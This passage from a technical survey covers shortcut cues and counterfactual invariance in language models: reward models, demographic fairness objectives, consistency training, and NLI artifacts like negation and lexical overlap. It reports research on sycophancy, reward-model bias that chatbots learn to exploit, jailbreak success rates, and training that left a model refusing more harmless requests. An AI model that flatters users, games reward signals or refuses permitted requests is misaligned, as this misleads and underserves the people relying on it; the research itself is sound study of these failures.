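Good rankings did not always lead to good decisions. With equal weights and answer-only training, accuracy on the maths task was 52%, although the AUROC was 0.68. The shift formula helps explain the low accuracy. Two of the three opinions ("correct" and "unsure") indicated a correct solution in the training data, so an equal-weight average is biased towards "correct". A solution with a 20% chance of being correct would score about 0.56. A user who wants yes-or-no answers therefore needs to adjust the threshold.

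The shortcut can also exist before any fine-tuning. On the reversed maths data, the original models had an average AUROC of 0.11, which shows that they tended to agree with the user. Equal weights raised this to 0.61. For occupation, where the original models relied less on gender, the average rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

The closest earlier method is out-of-context prompting, which Cotta and Maddison introduced in 2024. The language model rewrites the text to hide the shortcut, adds a randomly chosen value for the shortcut, and makes a prediction. It repeats this several times and takes the majority answer. Matton and colleagues credit Cotta and Maddison with showing that this achieves a form of invariance, but note that Cotta and Maddison did not study which weights are best. In Matton and colleagues' comparison, without fine-tuning, the method had an AUROC of 0.55 on the maths task and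 0.78 on the occupation task. One possible weakness is that in anticausal tasks the rewriting prompt instructs the model to preserve the label it originally predicted, which the shortcut may already have influenced.

Averaging hurts performance when the shortcut remains reliable. On maths data with the same association as in training, averaging with the weights selected using the tests lowered the AUROC of models trained on text and answer from 0.96 to 0.73. The user must also know the shortcut and all its values, and run the model once for each value.

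The occupation results may overstate performance on natural text. Few paralegals in the source data were men, so at least 456 of the 582 biographies in the reversed test set had already been edited to change the person's gender. The same procedure then edited them again for the averaging, and this second edit may be easier than editing a biography that no model has rewritten.

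## Invariance in reward models and open-ended generation

A chatbot can treat two people differently even when its answers have no labels to compare. Demir and colleagues had a small language model explain fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages, once to a man and once to a woman. The model gave both a similar comparison, but it also told the woman that a fixed rate was safer for women because of their lower average incomes and career interruptions.

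Requiring identical wording would be too strict, since a pronoun may rightly differ. Demir and colleagues therefore define invariance over a summary H(Y) of the answer Y, covering its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Let x and x′ be two versions of a prompt that differ only in someone's race or gender. The model is invariant if, for every possible summary h,

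P(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ P(H(Y) = h | x′)

No program can compute H for every kind of text, so developers cannot use this equation directly as a training objective. They usually use a reward model's score instead.

### Reward models that ignore a cue

A reward model assigns a score r(x, y) to an answer y for a prompt x. Developers train it on pairs of answers that annotators have compared, then use reinforcement learning to make a chatbot produce higher-scoring answers. If the annotators tended to favour long or flattering answers, the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and the chatbot learns to write them.

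In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply Veitch and colleagues' definition to the reward model, with the prompt and answer together as the input. They consider true counterfactuals too hard to obtain, since it is unclear what a 100-word answer would have said in 50 words. Instead, they sort answers into bins by length or another cue and add an MMD penalty on differences between the bins' scores. They tested both the marginal version of the penalty, which they call unconditional, and the conditional version, where the label is people's preference.

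To test flattery, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then sampled 50 answers to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. Two other tests measured how far a mention of prices or comedy pushed a sentiment prediction towards "positive". The last used DiscrimEval, a set of hypothetical decisions such as whether to prioritise a patient for a kidney transplant, to measure the influence of age, race and gender:

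| Measure | Ordinary reward model | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with the phrase in all 50 answers | 92.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |
| Bias from mentioning prices (Yelp) | 18.9 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy on those reviews | 71% | 98% | 99% |
| Bias from mentioning comedy (film reviews) | 20.1 | 12.4 | 8.0 |
| Accuracy on those reviews | 76% | 89% | 56% |
| Discrimination score | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

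The conditional penalty's success against flattery fits the earlier theory. The experimenters added the phrase "Yes, you are right" based on which answer was preferred, so the label caused the cue, as in MNLI, and the conditional signature is the right one. But the user in these prompts always suggested the correct answer, so the phrase was true. The test therefore measures a verbal habit and gives little evidence about whether the chatbot would agree with a false claim. On the film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced the bias most but lowered accuracy by 20 points.

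For length, a stronger penalty made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the extra words contain, since a longer answer may cover more.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports rewards that vary less with length than those in earlier work. The average reward for maths answers hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length bins. Similar averages do not establish counterfactual invariance, which requires each answer's reward to stay the same when only its length changes.

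Correcting one cue may also affect others. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) trained three open models to reduce gender bias and checked nine sensitive attributes. Overall results improved, but breaking them down by kind of question showed noticeable side effects on attributes the training did not target. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) likewise warns that reducing a single bias redirects optimisation pressure.

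### Scores under two prompts

The comparison is harder when the cue is in the prompt. Reward models usually learn by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Only the difference between two scores under the same prompt matters. Scores of 3 and 1 give the same loss as scores of 13 and 11, so nothing in training makes a 3 under one prompt equivalent to a 3 under another.

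Demir and colleagues examined this with a swap test on Skywork, an open reward model. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, kept those that did not mention race or gender, and scored each answer under both versions of its prompt. The answer was identical, so any difference came from the prompt:

| | Race (white minus Black) | Gender (male minus female) |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in score | +0.243 | +0.236 |
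| Share of comparisons with a higher score under the white or male prompt | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Average difference for answers to the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Average difference for answers to the Black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

The average difference of about 0.24 is hard to interpret, because scores for the two prompts are not on a common scale. It also has no effect on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method in this study, because GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt.

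The gap between the last two rows does affect training. Half of that gap (0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender) is the bonus an answer gets when the reward model scores it under the prompt it was written for. GRPO therefore rewards a chatbot for tailoring its answers to race and gender, even when neither matters.

### Four training objectives

To counter this, Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts, 1,636 differing in race (Black or white) and 946 in gender (female or male). They gave each pair one of three labels:

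| Label | Pairs | Desired answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | the same in substance and tone | cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | different where the trait matters | notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | either is acceptable | advice before a blind date |

The four objectives each add a comparison between the two prompts in an invariant pair. Three use rewards, and two of those also need a rewriting rule τ, which swaps words such as "she" and "he" but leaves phrases such as "Black Friday" unchanged.

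- **Response Matching** penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. This also penalises harmless differences, such as a pronoun.
- **Reward Symmetrization** scores each answer under its own prompt and, after rewriting, under the other prompt, then averages the two scores. An answer that scores 10 and 2 still beats one that scores 5 and 5.
- **Reward Expectation Matching** penalises the squared difference between the average score of answers to x, scored under x, and that of answers to x′, scored under x′. These averages share no scale.
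- **Transformed Reward Expectation Matching** makes both comparisons under a single prompt.

With y an answer to x and y′ an answer to x′, the last objective minimises

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

Suppose a chatbot gives men and women equivalent answers, but the reward model adds 0.24 to every score under the male prompt. Reward Expectation Matching finds a gap of 0.24 and pushes the chatbot to give men worse answers and women better ones. The transformed version finds no gap, because the 0.24 appears on both sides of the comparison under the male prompt and cancels out.

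Equal average scores do not guarantee equal content. For example, a balanced comparison of mortgages and a recommendation to choose a fixed rate could receive the same reward.

### Helpfulness and demographic differences

Demir and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,000 prompts that did not refer to people. The resulting model was nearly invariant but unhelpful. They then trained it for 1,000 steps on invariant pairs, using either ordinary GRPO or GRPO with one of the four objectives added.

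Ordinary GRPO raised the reward on separate test prompts, but it increased the effect of race and gender on DiscrimEval decisions and ended with the largest gap of all the methods. A panel of language models scored the answers on substance, tone, assumptions about ability and unrequested remarks about race or gender, and GRPO lowered all four scores. For instance, when the user asked how to help "black grandma" choose a Medicare plan, the model recommended "culturally competent" support, which it did not mention for "white grandma".

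All four objectives reached a similar reward with smaller demographic differences, and the judges scored the transformed version highest. Its remaining failures were mostly unrequested remarks, such as adding "male or female" to a description of how chefs train. But the objectives only slowed the growth of the differences and did not restore the starting model's invariance. Doubling the weight of the transformed objective narrowed the DiscrimEval gap further but reduced the reward and the judges' scores.

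The evidence comes from one small model and one reward model, and individual ratings are noisy. The three judges gave identical ratings 81% of the time, but most ratings were near the top of the scale, and chance-corrected agreement was only 0.26 (where 1 is perfect).

Wang, Zhao and colleagues found a more mixed pattern. Reinforcement learning with their ordinary reward model raised the average DiscrimEval score from 0.007 to 0.018 when the questions stated people's demographics, which agrees with the later result. The score fell from 0.334 to 0.224 when the questions only implied demographics, for example through names.

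Multiple-choice tests can miss these problems. On BBQ, a benchmark for stereotypes, a model trained with ordinary GRPO looked no more biased than the starting model, although its free-text answers had become worse on every measure. Response Matching did well on multiple-choice questions but poorly on free text, where its two answers began alike and then diverged.

### Consistency training

If the model already behaves well when the cue is absent, its own behaviour can serve as the target. Consistency training pairs a clean prompt with a version that contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and trains the model to treat the second like the first. The methods differ in what they match:

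| Method | Taken from the clean prompt | Training on the prompt with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) | the model's written answer, usually with its reasoning | produce the same text |
| Activation consistency training (ACT) | the network's internal activations | produce similar activations on the words the prompts share at the end |
| Debiasing-DPO | the model's reasoning | prefer it to the reasoning the cue produces |

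Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced BCT in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* and tested it on GPT-3.5. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. When the cue was a user's suggestion, BCT reduced this increase from 23 percentage points to 3, while a control that trained the model on its own answers to prompts without cues reduced it to 16.

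Training on suggested answers also reduced the average across eight other biases from 43 to 27. It hardly helped when the model had to judge two answers and the cue was their order (51 to 49). Chua and colleagues suspect this is because there is no extra text to ignore.

BCT needs no correct labels, so it can preserve mistakes. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital when nobody suggests an answer, BCT trains it to keep saying Sydney when the user suggests Canberra. Chua and colleagues chose the suggested answers at random, so the suggestions in their data carried no information. Real users are often right, so a model that ignores their suggestions entirely discards evidence.

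*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) introduced ACT and compared it with BCT. On questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, Gemma 3 27B avoided that answer 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0% and improved less, to 89.2% after BCT and 86.7% after ACT. The two methods work differently inside the network. In a smaller model, BCT made the activations for prompts with and without the suggestion less alike, although the answers became more consistent.

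They also tested jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in text designed to get around a model's refusal. BCT cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. However, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% on one test, so the model had become less sensitive to whether a request was actually harmful. Irpan and colleagues point out that consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe, so they used only harmful requests that the model refused when the jailbreak text was absent.

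In *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, Nam and Demszky (2026) studied models that rate teaching from classroom transcripts. Giving a model facts about the teacher's background changed ratings of the same transcript by up to 1.48 points on a seven-point scale, and giving it the user's own rating changed them by up to 2.82 points.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to make one answer more likely relative to another. Used alone, it removed the bias, but several models became constant predictors, giving every transcript the same score. Nam and Demszky therefore combined it with training on expert ratings. This reduced bias by 84% on average, although the correlation with expert ratings was still only 0.16 to 0.23.

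The models had trained only on statements about the teacher's experience. The benefit mostly carried over to statements about education and certificates. It did not reliably carry over to the user's own rating, whose influence on one model rose from 3.22 to 3.83 points.

The clean prompt is harder to define for race and gender. One option is to remove the trait, but the model may then answer as it would for a typical user. Demir and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the two versions with each other, so neither has to be the standard.

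### Who decides that a trait is irrelevant?

A model that always ignored race, sex and religion would sometimes be wrong. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a shop that forbids employees to cover their heads. US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religion, so the shop may have to accept a hijab but not a baseball cap. Yet of the 37 fairness benchmarks Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault.

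Their own benchmark has 16,000 questions. Half require the model to distinguish between groups, and the other half require it to treat them equally. A model that always answers "neither group" gets every question in the first half wrong, just as a constant predictor fails a sensitivity test. They warn that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at recognising real differences.

Wang, Phan and colleagues also separate descriptive questions, which facts or law can settle, from normative ones, which depend on values. One descriptive question is whether a synagogue may require its director to be Jewish. A normative example asks whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts, and people who reject the benchmark's values can reasonably reject its answer. They therefore advise against averaging scores across the different sets of questions.

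Demir and colleagues face the same difficulty in labelling their pairs. They wrote the labelling policy with domain experts and used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to apply it. A pair counts as dependent if, for example, the trait changes a health assessment or the request concerns a resource that differs between groups. They acknowledge that the labels involve contestable value judgements.

One pair labelled invariant consists of questions about how "a black person" and "a white person" can reach a long-term savings goal. A model answered the first by suggesting Black-led financial institutions and community workshops, which the judges were instructed to treat as a fault. Some users would find these suggestions patronising, but someone who mentions their race may want them. A language model wrote at least one version of every pair, so there is often no real user whose intentions could show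 whether the two answers should differ.

Demir and colleagues also trained models on invariant and dependent prompts together, applying their objectives only to the invariant pairs. The judges' scores for dependent answers fell under ordinary GRPO but stayed close to the starting model's under the two objectives tested. However, the final DiscrimEval gap was as large as under ordinary GRPO. Models trained with the transformed objective also gave fewer correct answers to multiple-choice questions where the groups should be treated differently.

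## Are negation, lexical overlap and hypothesis-only cues spurious?

Researchers often call three cues in natural language inference spurious. Negation words suggest contradiction, a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words suggests entailment, and the hypothesis alone often predicts the label. Whether a model should be invariant to a cue depends on what the counterfactual changes and on whether the true label changes with it.

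### Negation words

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [P(word, label) / (P(word) P(label))]

"Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts, because they come from shortcuts crowdworkers take when writing hypotheses quickly. Even the five words most typical of contradiction in MNLI each appear in only 0.1% to 7.6% of the contradictions.

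But counterexamples are rare. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses an MNLI training set of 206,175 pairs, and only 1,521 of them are entailments with one of those four words.

The habit also depends on who writes the hypotheses. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the three words most typical of contradiction were all negations when lay people wrote the hypotheses. When experts wrote them under a different protocol, only one of the top three was a negation.

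The simplest counterfactual deletes the negation. Here is the effect on the hypothesis "The shop is not open" with three different premises:

| Premise | Label with "not" | Label without "not" |
|---|---|---|
| The shop is closed. | entailment | contradiction |
| The shop is serving customers. | contradiction | entailment |
| The shop sells shoes. | neutral | neutral |

For each of the first two premises, a model that gave the same answer with and without "not" would get one version wrong. *LawngNLI* (2022), a dataset with long legal premises, calls such negation "pivotal" and includes it in half of its hypotheses so that the negation does not predict the label.

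Deleting "not" does not always change the label. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, the premise describes a woman as happy, and in the hypothesis she angrily says that something will not work. The pair is a contradiction with or without "not". To see how often the label changes, they had a language model replace the cue in 20 randomly chosen examples and labelled the results themselves. The probability of necessity (PN) was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for added punctuation. The sample is too small to show whether negation or word overlap has the higher PN, but both are clearly above zero.

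Training a model to ignore negation words can therefore do harm. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) studies a simple linear classifier with two labels, trained on edited examples that keep their original labels. Some of the edits change the true label unnoticed. If more than half do, the classifier fails, even when the edits cover every shortcut. If Joshi and colleagues' estimate is roughly right, randomly replacing negation words would exceed that limit.

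### The intention to negate

Veitch and colleagues avoid this problem by defining Z as the writer's intention to negate, and changing that intention leaves the label fixed. For the premise "The shop is serving customers", the counterfactual of "The shop is not open" could be "The shop is closed". A model can be invariant to Z and still label both sentences correctly.

This makes the definition workable. A classifier that interprets both sentences correctly passes. One that predicts contradiction only when "not" appears fails, because its prediction changes for "The shop is closed". Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual invariance is the wrong goal for features like negation, but they consider a different intervention, in which changing the word can also change the label. Veitch and colleagues hold the label fixed while the wording changes.

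The new definition is much harder to test, partly because nobody records a writer's intentions. Veitch and colleagues use the presence of a negation word as a stand-in. The list in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* has only the four words above, so a hypothesis with "not" or "isn't" would count as having no negation. Someone also has to rewrite each sentence while keeping its label, and two writers may do so differently.

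A premise such as "Nobody came to the meeting" may both prompt writers to use negation and be harder for a model to interpret. Even an invariant predictor could then make different predictions for negated and unnegated hypotheses with the same label. In this case, the premise is the missing common cause that Veitch and colleagues name as their main limitation.

Their MNLI experiment does not show whether training made the model invariant to the intention. The conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy, but they did not compare predictions on rewritten pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava came closer to the test this definition requires by having a language model remove a cue while preserving the relation.

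### Negation in current models

A model that handles negation correctly should react to "not" only when it bears on the hypothesis. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* with simple sentences such as "John did not visit PlaceA". The model reads one or three assumptions and decides whether the hypothesis must be true, must be false or could be either.

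They propose that models follow a two-part rule. The model looks for an assumption about the same event as the claim. If there is none, the answer is "cannot be determined". If there is one, the claim is true when both sentences affirm the event or both deny it, and false otherwise. The earlier coin example has the same structure.

One experiment used three assumptions, only one of which matched the claim. Doan and colleagues added or removed a negation and measured the change in the model's preference for "true" over "false", as a difference between two raw scores (logits):

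| | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average change after editing the matching assumption | 14.3 | 10.2 |
| Average change after editing another assumption | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Answers unchanged after editing another assumption | 98.9% | 92.1% |

Both models were therefore sensitive to negation where it mattered and nearly invariant to it elsewhere. They were not typical, though. Doan and colleagues tried seven open models of similar size, and only three passed all the preliminary tests with more than 85% accuracy.

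Natural sentences were harder. They assembled 155 sets of four pairs from MNLI, with and without negation in the premise and in the hypothesis, where the labels follow the rule. Qwen3-8B labelled 80.2% of the pairs correctly and got all four right in 54.8% of the sets. Phi-4 Mini labelled 54.8% of the pairs correctly and got all four right in 18.1% of the sets. The errors may come from other parts of the sentences, so they do not show that the models treat "not" as a sign of contradiction.

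Doan and colleagues also found a part of each model's internal activations that determined whether it answered "true" or "false" for a matching event. They located it using only sentences with "did not", but it worked almost as well in sentences with "failed to", which contains no negation word. So the models appear to represent something closer to the meaning of negation than to a particular word.

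### Lexical overlap

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, describe three rules that a model might learn from the words that the two sentences share. The table gives the number of MNLI training pairs that support and contradict each rule:

| Rule | The premise entails | Example where the rule fails | Support | Contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
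| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

Each row includes the cases in the row below it. The first rule is right for 89% of the MNLI pairs it applies to. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn a separate negation rule for these cases and keep the overlap rule.

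To test for these rules, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a set of 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. Every hypothesis consists of words from its premise, but only half of the pairs are entailments. They merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment", because the difference was often unclear for these sentences.

The four models tested did well on MNLI and almost always recognised the entailments in HANS. On the non-entailments, they scored below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

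HANS is also harder than MNLI for people. Crowdworkers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in other research. But they did about equally well on HANS's entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so the rules cannot explain most of their mistakes. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS.

McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data. BERT does well on other tests that require it to tell subjects from objects, but training on MNLI does little to make it use this ability. When they added 30,000 new pairs like those in HANS to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. The improvement did not always carry over to new kinds of sentence. When the added data included many non-entailments with a passive premise but no entailments with one, BERT scored 0% on entailments with a passive premise.

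### Editing the overlap

Joshi and colleagues' earlier example, set out in full, shows why "the same pair with less overlap" is not a single counterfactual. The premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor":

| Hypothesis | Words found in the premise | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The actor paid the doctor. | 5 of 5 | entailment |
| The teacher paid the doctor. | 4 of 5 | neutral |
| The actor liked the doctor. | 4 of 5 | neutral |
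| The actor paid the guard. | 4 of 5 | neutral |
| An actor paid the doctor. | 4 of 5 | entailment |
| The doctor paid the actor. | 5 of 5 | not entailment |

The middle four rows all reduce the overlap by the same amount, but only one keeps the label, so setting Z to "four words in five" does not specify which text should result. The last row, which follows McCoy and colleagues' example, keeps every word in common but changes the label. A model therefore has to compare the words in the two sentences, but it cannot determine the label from the amount of overlap alone.

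An analyst could try the same fix as for negation and let Z be the writer's decision to reuse the premise's words. The counterfactual would then be a paraphrase, such as "The performer gave the physician money", and the model should still predict entailment. This is a reasonable invariance test, but a model can pass it while using overlap as evidence, as long as it also recognises synonyms.

The choice of test set matters too. Joshi and colleagues trained two models on MNLI and tested them on HANS and on pairs from MNLI's own development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise:

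| Model | HANS entailment | HANS non-entailment | High-overlap MNLI entailment | High-overlap MNLI non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

On HANS, RoBERTa-large seems to depend heavily on overlap, with a gap of 43.7 percentage points between entailments and non-entailments. On natural pairs from MNLI, the gap is 3.5 points. Both sets have high overlap, but many HANS non-entailments also require the model to understand passives or words like "probably", which are rare in MNLI. A low score on HANS can therefore reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on overlap. The MNLI pairs can hide reliance on overlap, because a model may identify some non-entailments from other cues, such as negation.

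### Balancing and erasing a cue

Joshi and colleagues also asked whether the usual remedies work for a cue that the model needs. They compared lexical overlap with an artificial cue, "!!" at the end of the hypothesis, which never affects the label.

For each cue, they split the training data in two by that cue and balanced the labels within each half. They then trained RoBERTa-large on one half and tested it on both. When the cue was punctuation, accuracy was similar on the two halves. When it was lexical overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs (less than 20% of words in common), especially those labeled entailment, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training.

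Their explanation is that the two halves require different knowledge. A high-overlap entailment may require knowing only that "whole week" means the same as "entire week", while a low-overlap one may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. If so, the model's accuracy varies because some pairs are harder for it, and we shouldn't expect balancing to equalize accuracy across the groups.

In a second experiment, they tried to remove each cue from the model's internal representation. The method, iterative null-space projection, trains a simple classifier to detect the cue, removes the information that classifier used, and repeats. After about 300 rounds, overlap had become much harder to detect, and accuracy on high-overlap non-entailments had fallen sharply. Removing the punctuation cue did little harm. When they removed negation, accuracy held up much better than it had for overlap, but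 eventually dropped suddenly.

This many rounds of removal may also destroy unrelated information. The punctuation result makes it less likely that this loss explains the whole drop, but does not rule it out.

The same experiments give reason for caution when interpreting a model's internal representations. Before any debiasing, a simple classifier could detect overlap from RoBERTa's representation with 90.5% accuracy. After four methods meant to reduce reliance on the cue, its accuracy was still 88% to 92%. Overlap remains detectable because interpreting the pair requires it, so detecting it does not show that the model misuses it. By a second measure, two of the methods made punctuation much harder to extract, but the other two had little effect.

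### Recent results on overlap

Ravuru and Srivastava report that BERT-base, after ordinary training, gets 9.5% accuracy on the HANS non-entailments that test the lexical overlap rule. When they trained the model to discount the shortcuts their system had found, accuracy on these examples rose to 54.3%, while accuracy on MNLI fell by less than one point. The result varied between training runs, with a reported spread of 19 points.

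*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned newer LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI. Its training method, which adds a plain-language description of the task, improved their accuracy on HANS, mostly on the non-entailments. The baseline models were therefore making errors on this half of HANS, where the overlap rules fail. Fine-tuning on MNLI can itself teach a model these rules, so we can't tell from either result how a frontier model would do without that fine-tuning.

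New datasets still contain the lexical overlap cue. *SEA-NLI* (2026), on Southeast Asian culture, tested a rule that predicts entailment for the highest overlap, contradiction for medium overlap and neutral for the lowest. The rule's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 57% on the unfiltered data and fell after filtering to 54% on the normal version and 40% on the hard version.

*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tended to do better on datasets whose metaphorical sentence pairs had more lexical overlap. Those datasets also had shorter sentences, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of overlap.

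### The hypothesis alone

A hypothesis-only model never sees the premise, so its predictions cannot depend on how the two sentences are related. Even so, Gururangan and colleagues' classifier labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would give 34.3%. On MNLI's two test sets, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

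Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, also tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets. On six of them, the model was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The largest gains were on SNLI and MNLI, whose hypotheses people had written on request.

Crowdworkers' habits explain much of this. To write an entailment, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose or a cause. For a contradiction, they often described someone as asleep, since a sleeping person is not doing whatever the premise describes. The sample answers in SNLI's instructions, which included "There are animals outdoors" and "to catch a stick", may have encouraged some of these habits.

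Models trained on full pairs do better where hypothesis-only cues help. Gururangan and colleagues called a test pair "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" otherwise. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the role of the cues, since an easy pair may be easy for legitimate reasons.

Gururangan and colleagues point out that these habits do not make any single example wrong. A developer cannot solve the problem by simply deleting the easy examples. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which creates a new artifact.

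### Habits and statistics

"The hypothesis predicts the label" combines two claims that need different treatment.

Some hypothesis-only cues come from habits of wording. *HypoNLI* (2020) reports that 85.2% of the hypotheses that mention "video games" are contradictions. If the premise is "Two men are repairing a roof", the hypothesis "The men are playing video games" is still a contradiction when "video games" is changed to "chess", so a model's prediction should stay the same. Likewise, "The dogs are running to catch a stick" and "The dogs are running after a stick" are both neutral if the premise says only that the dogs are running. Requiring invariance makes sense for these cues as long as the new wording preserves the relation between premise and hypothesis. Changing "playing video games" to "working outside" would not preserve it.

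The other claim is about a statistic of the whole dataset. That statistic has no value for a single pair, so there is no Z to change and no counterfactual text to write. Removing the premise doesn't produce a counterfactual either, because the label describes a relation between the premise and the hypothesis.

The statistic can also have a legitimate source. In one of Poliak and colleagues' datasets, the task is to judge whether the participants in an event have certain properties. Their model correctly predicted that "Experts were sentient" is true and that "The campaign was sentient" is false. Poliak and colleagues distinguish learning this kind of fact about experts and campaigns from learning a writer's habits. Rewording the hypotheses would not remove this information.

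### Changing the premise

To find out whether a model relies on the hypothesis alone, an analyst can keep the hypothesis and change the premise. Here are three premises for "The dogs are sleeping":

| Premise | Label |
|---|---|
| Two dogs are running through a field. | contradiction |
| Two dogs are asleep on the porch. | entailment |
| Two dogs are at home. | neutral |

A hypothesis-only model gives the same answer to all three items in such a set, so it gets exactly one right. The test does not require the analyst to know which words the model uses. It is a sensitivity test, in which the label changes while the cue stays in place.

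The same design works for the other two cues. In the earlier table, "The shop is not open" keeps its negation while the premise changes to make it true, false or undetermined. McCoy and colleagues' opening example keeps the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" and changes the premise from "The judge was paid by the actor" to "The actor was paid by the judge". The new premise still contains every word of the hypothesis but no longer entails it.

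Kaushik and colleagues' revised premises are a larger test of this kind. BERT trained on the original pairs did far worse on them than on unrevised pairs.

The test is less useful when background knowledge settles the answer. If the hypothesis is "Paris is the capital of France", hardly any ordinary premise should change a model's prediction. Poliak and colleagues accept such knowledge as part of understanding language, but think interesting cases of inference should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis.

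### Hypothesis cues in recent models and data

Current language models can also benefit from these cues without any training on the task. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis divided MNLI pairs by whether a hypothesis-only classifier got them right. After all the nouns were deleted, the three language models that had kept the most accuracy did better on the pairs the classifier got right than on the rest. They did worse on those pairs when function words, such as "not" and "some", were deleted.

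The reversal is good evidence that the models used those words when the nouns were missing, but weaker evidence that they use them in intact sentences, where they have the premise's full content and may not need the cue. Damaged text also pushes models towards a single answer. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI pairs, up from 52%. It kept 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy, and 49% after a correction for this bias.

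Hypotheses written by language models show the same habits. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained a hypothesis-only BERT classifier on SNLI, then tested it on hypotheses written by GPT-4. It scored 88%, compared with 72% on SNLI itself, so the habits it learned from human writers predicted the labels of GPT-4's hypotheses even better.

Dataset builders still report hypothesis-only baselines, but what they compare them with matters. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) concludes that its data have few artifacts because its hypothesis-only accuracy is similar to that of other benchmarks. This is weak evidence because some of the best-known benchmarks have many artifacts.

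An ordinary test set may also hide the benefit of a remedy. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight in training to examples that a hypothesis-only model classifies easily. Without this step, accuracy on SNLI was only 0.20 percentage points lower. SNLI's test pairs contain the same patterns as its training pairs, so relying on those patterns reduces a model's test accuracy very little.

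Mixing genres does not solve the problem either, because people given the same writing task develop similar habits in each genre. Grunenwald and colleagues report that invariant risk minimization helped little in earlier work that treated MNLI's genres as separate environments. The method worked better when researchers built environments that differed in how common a known cue was.

### Verdicts

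| Cue | Intervention | Effect on the label | Verdict | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
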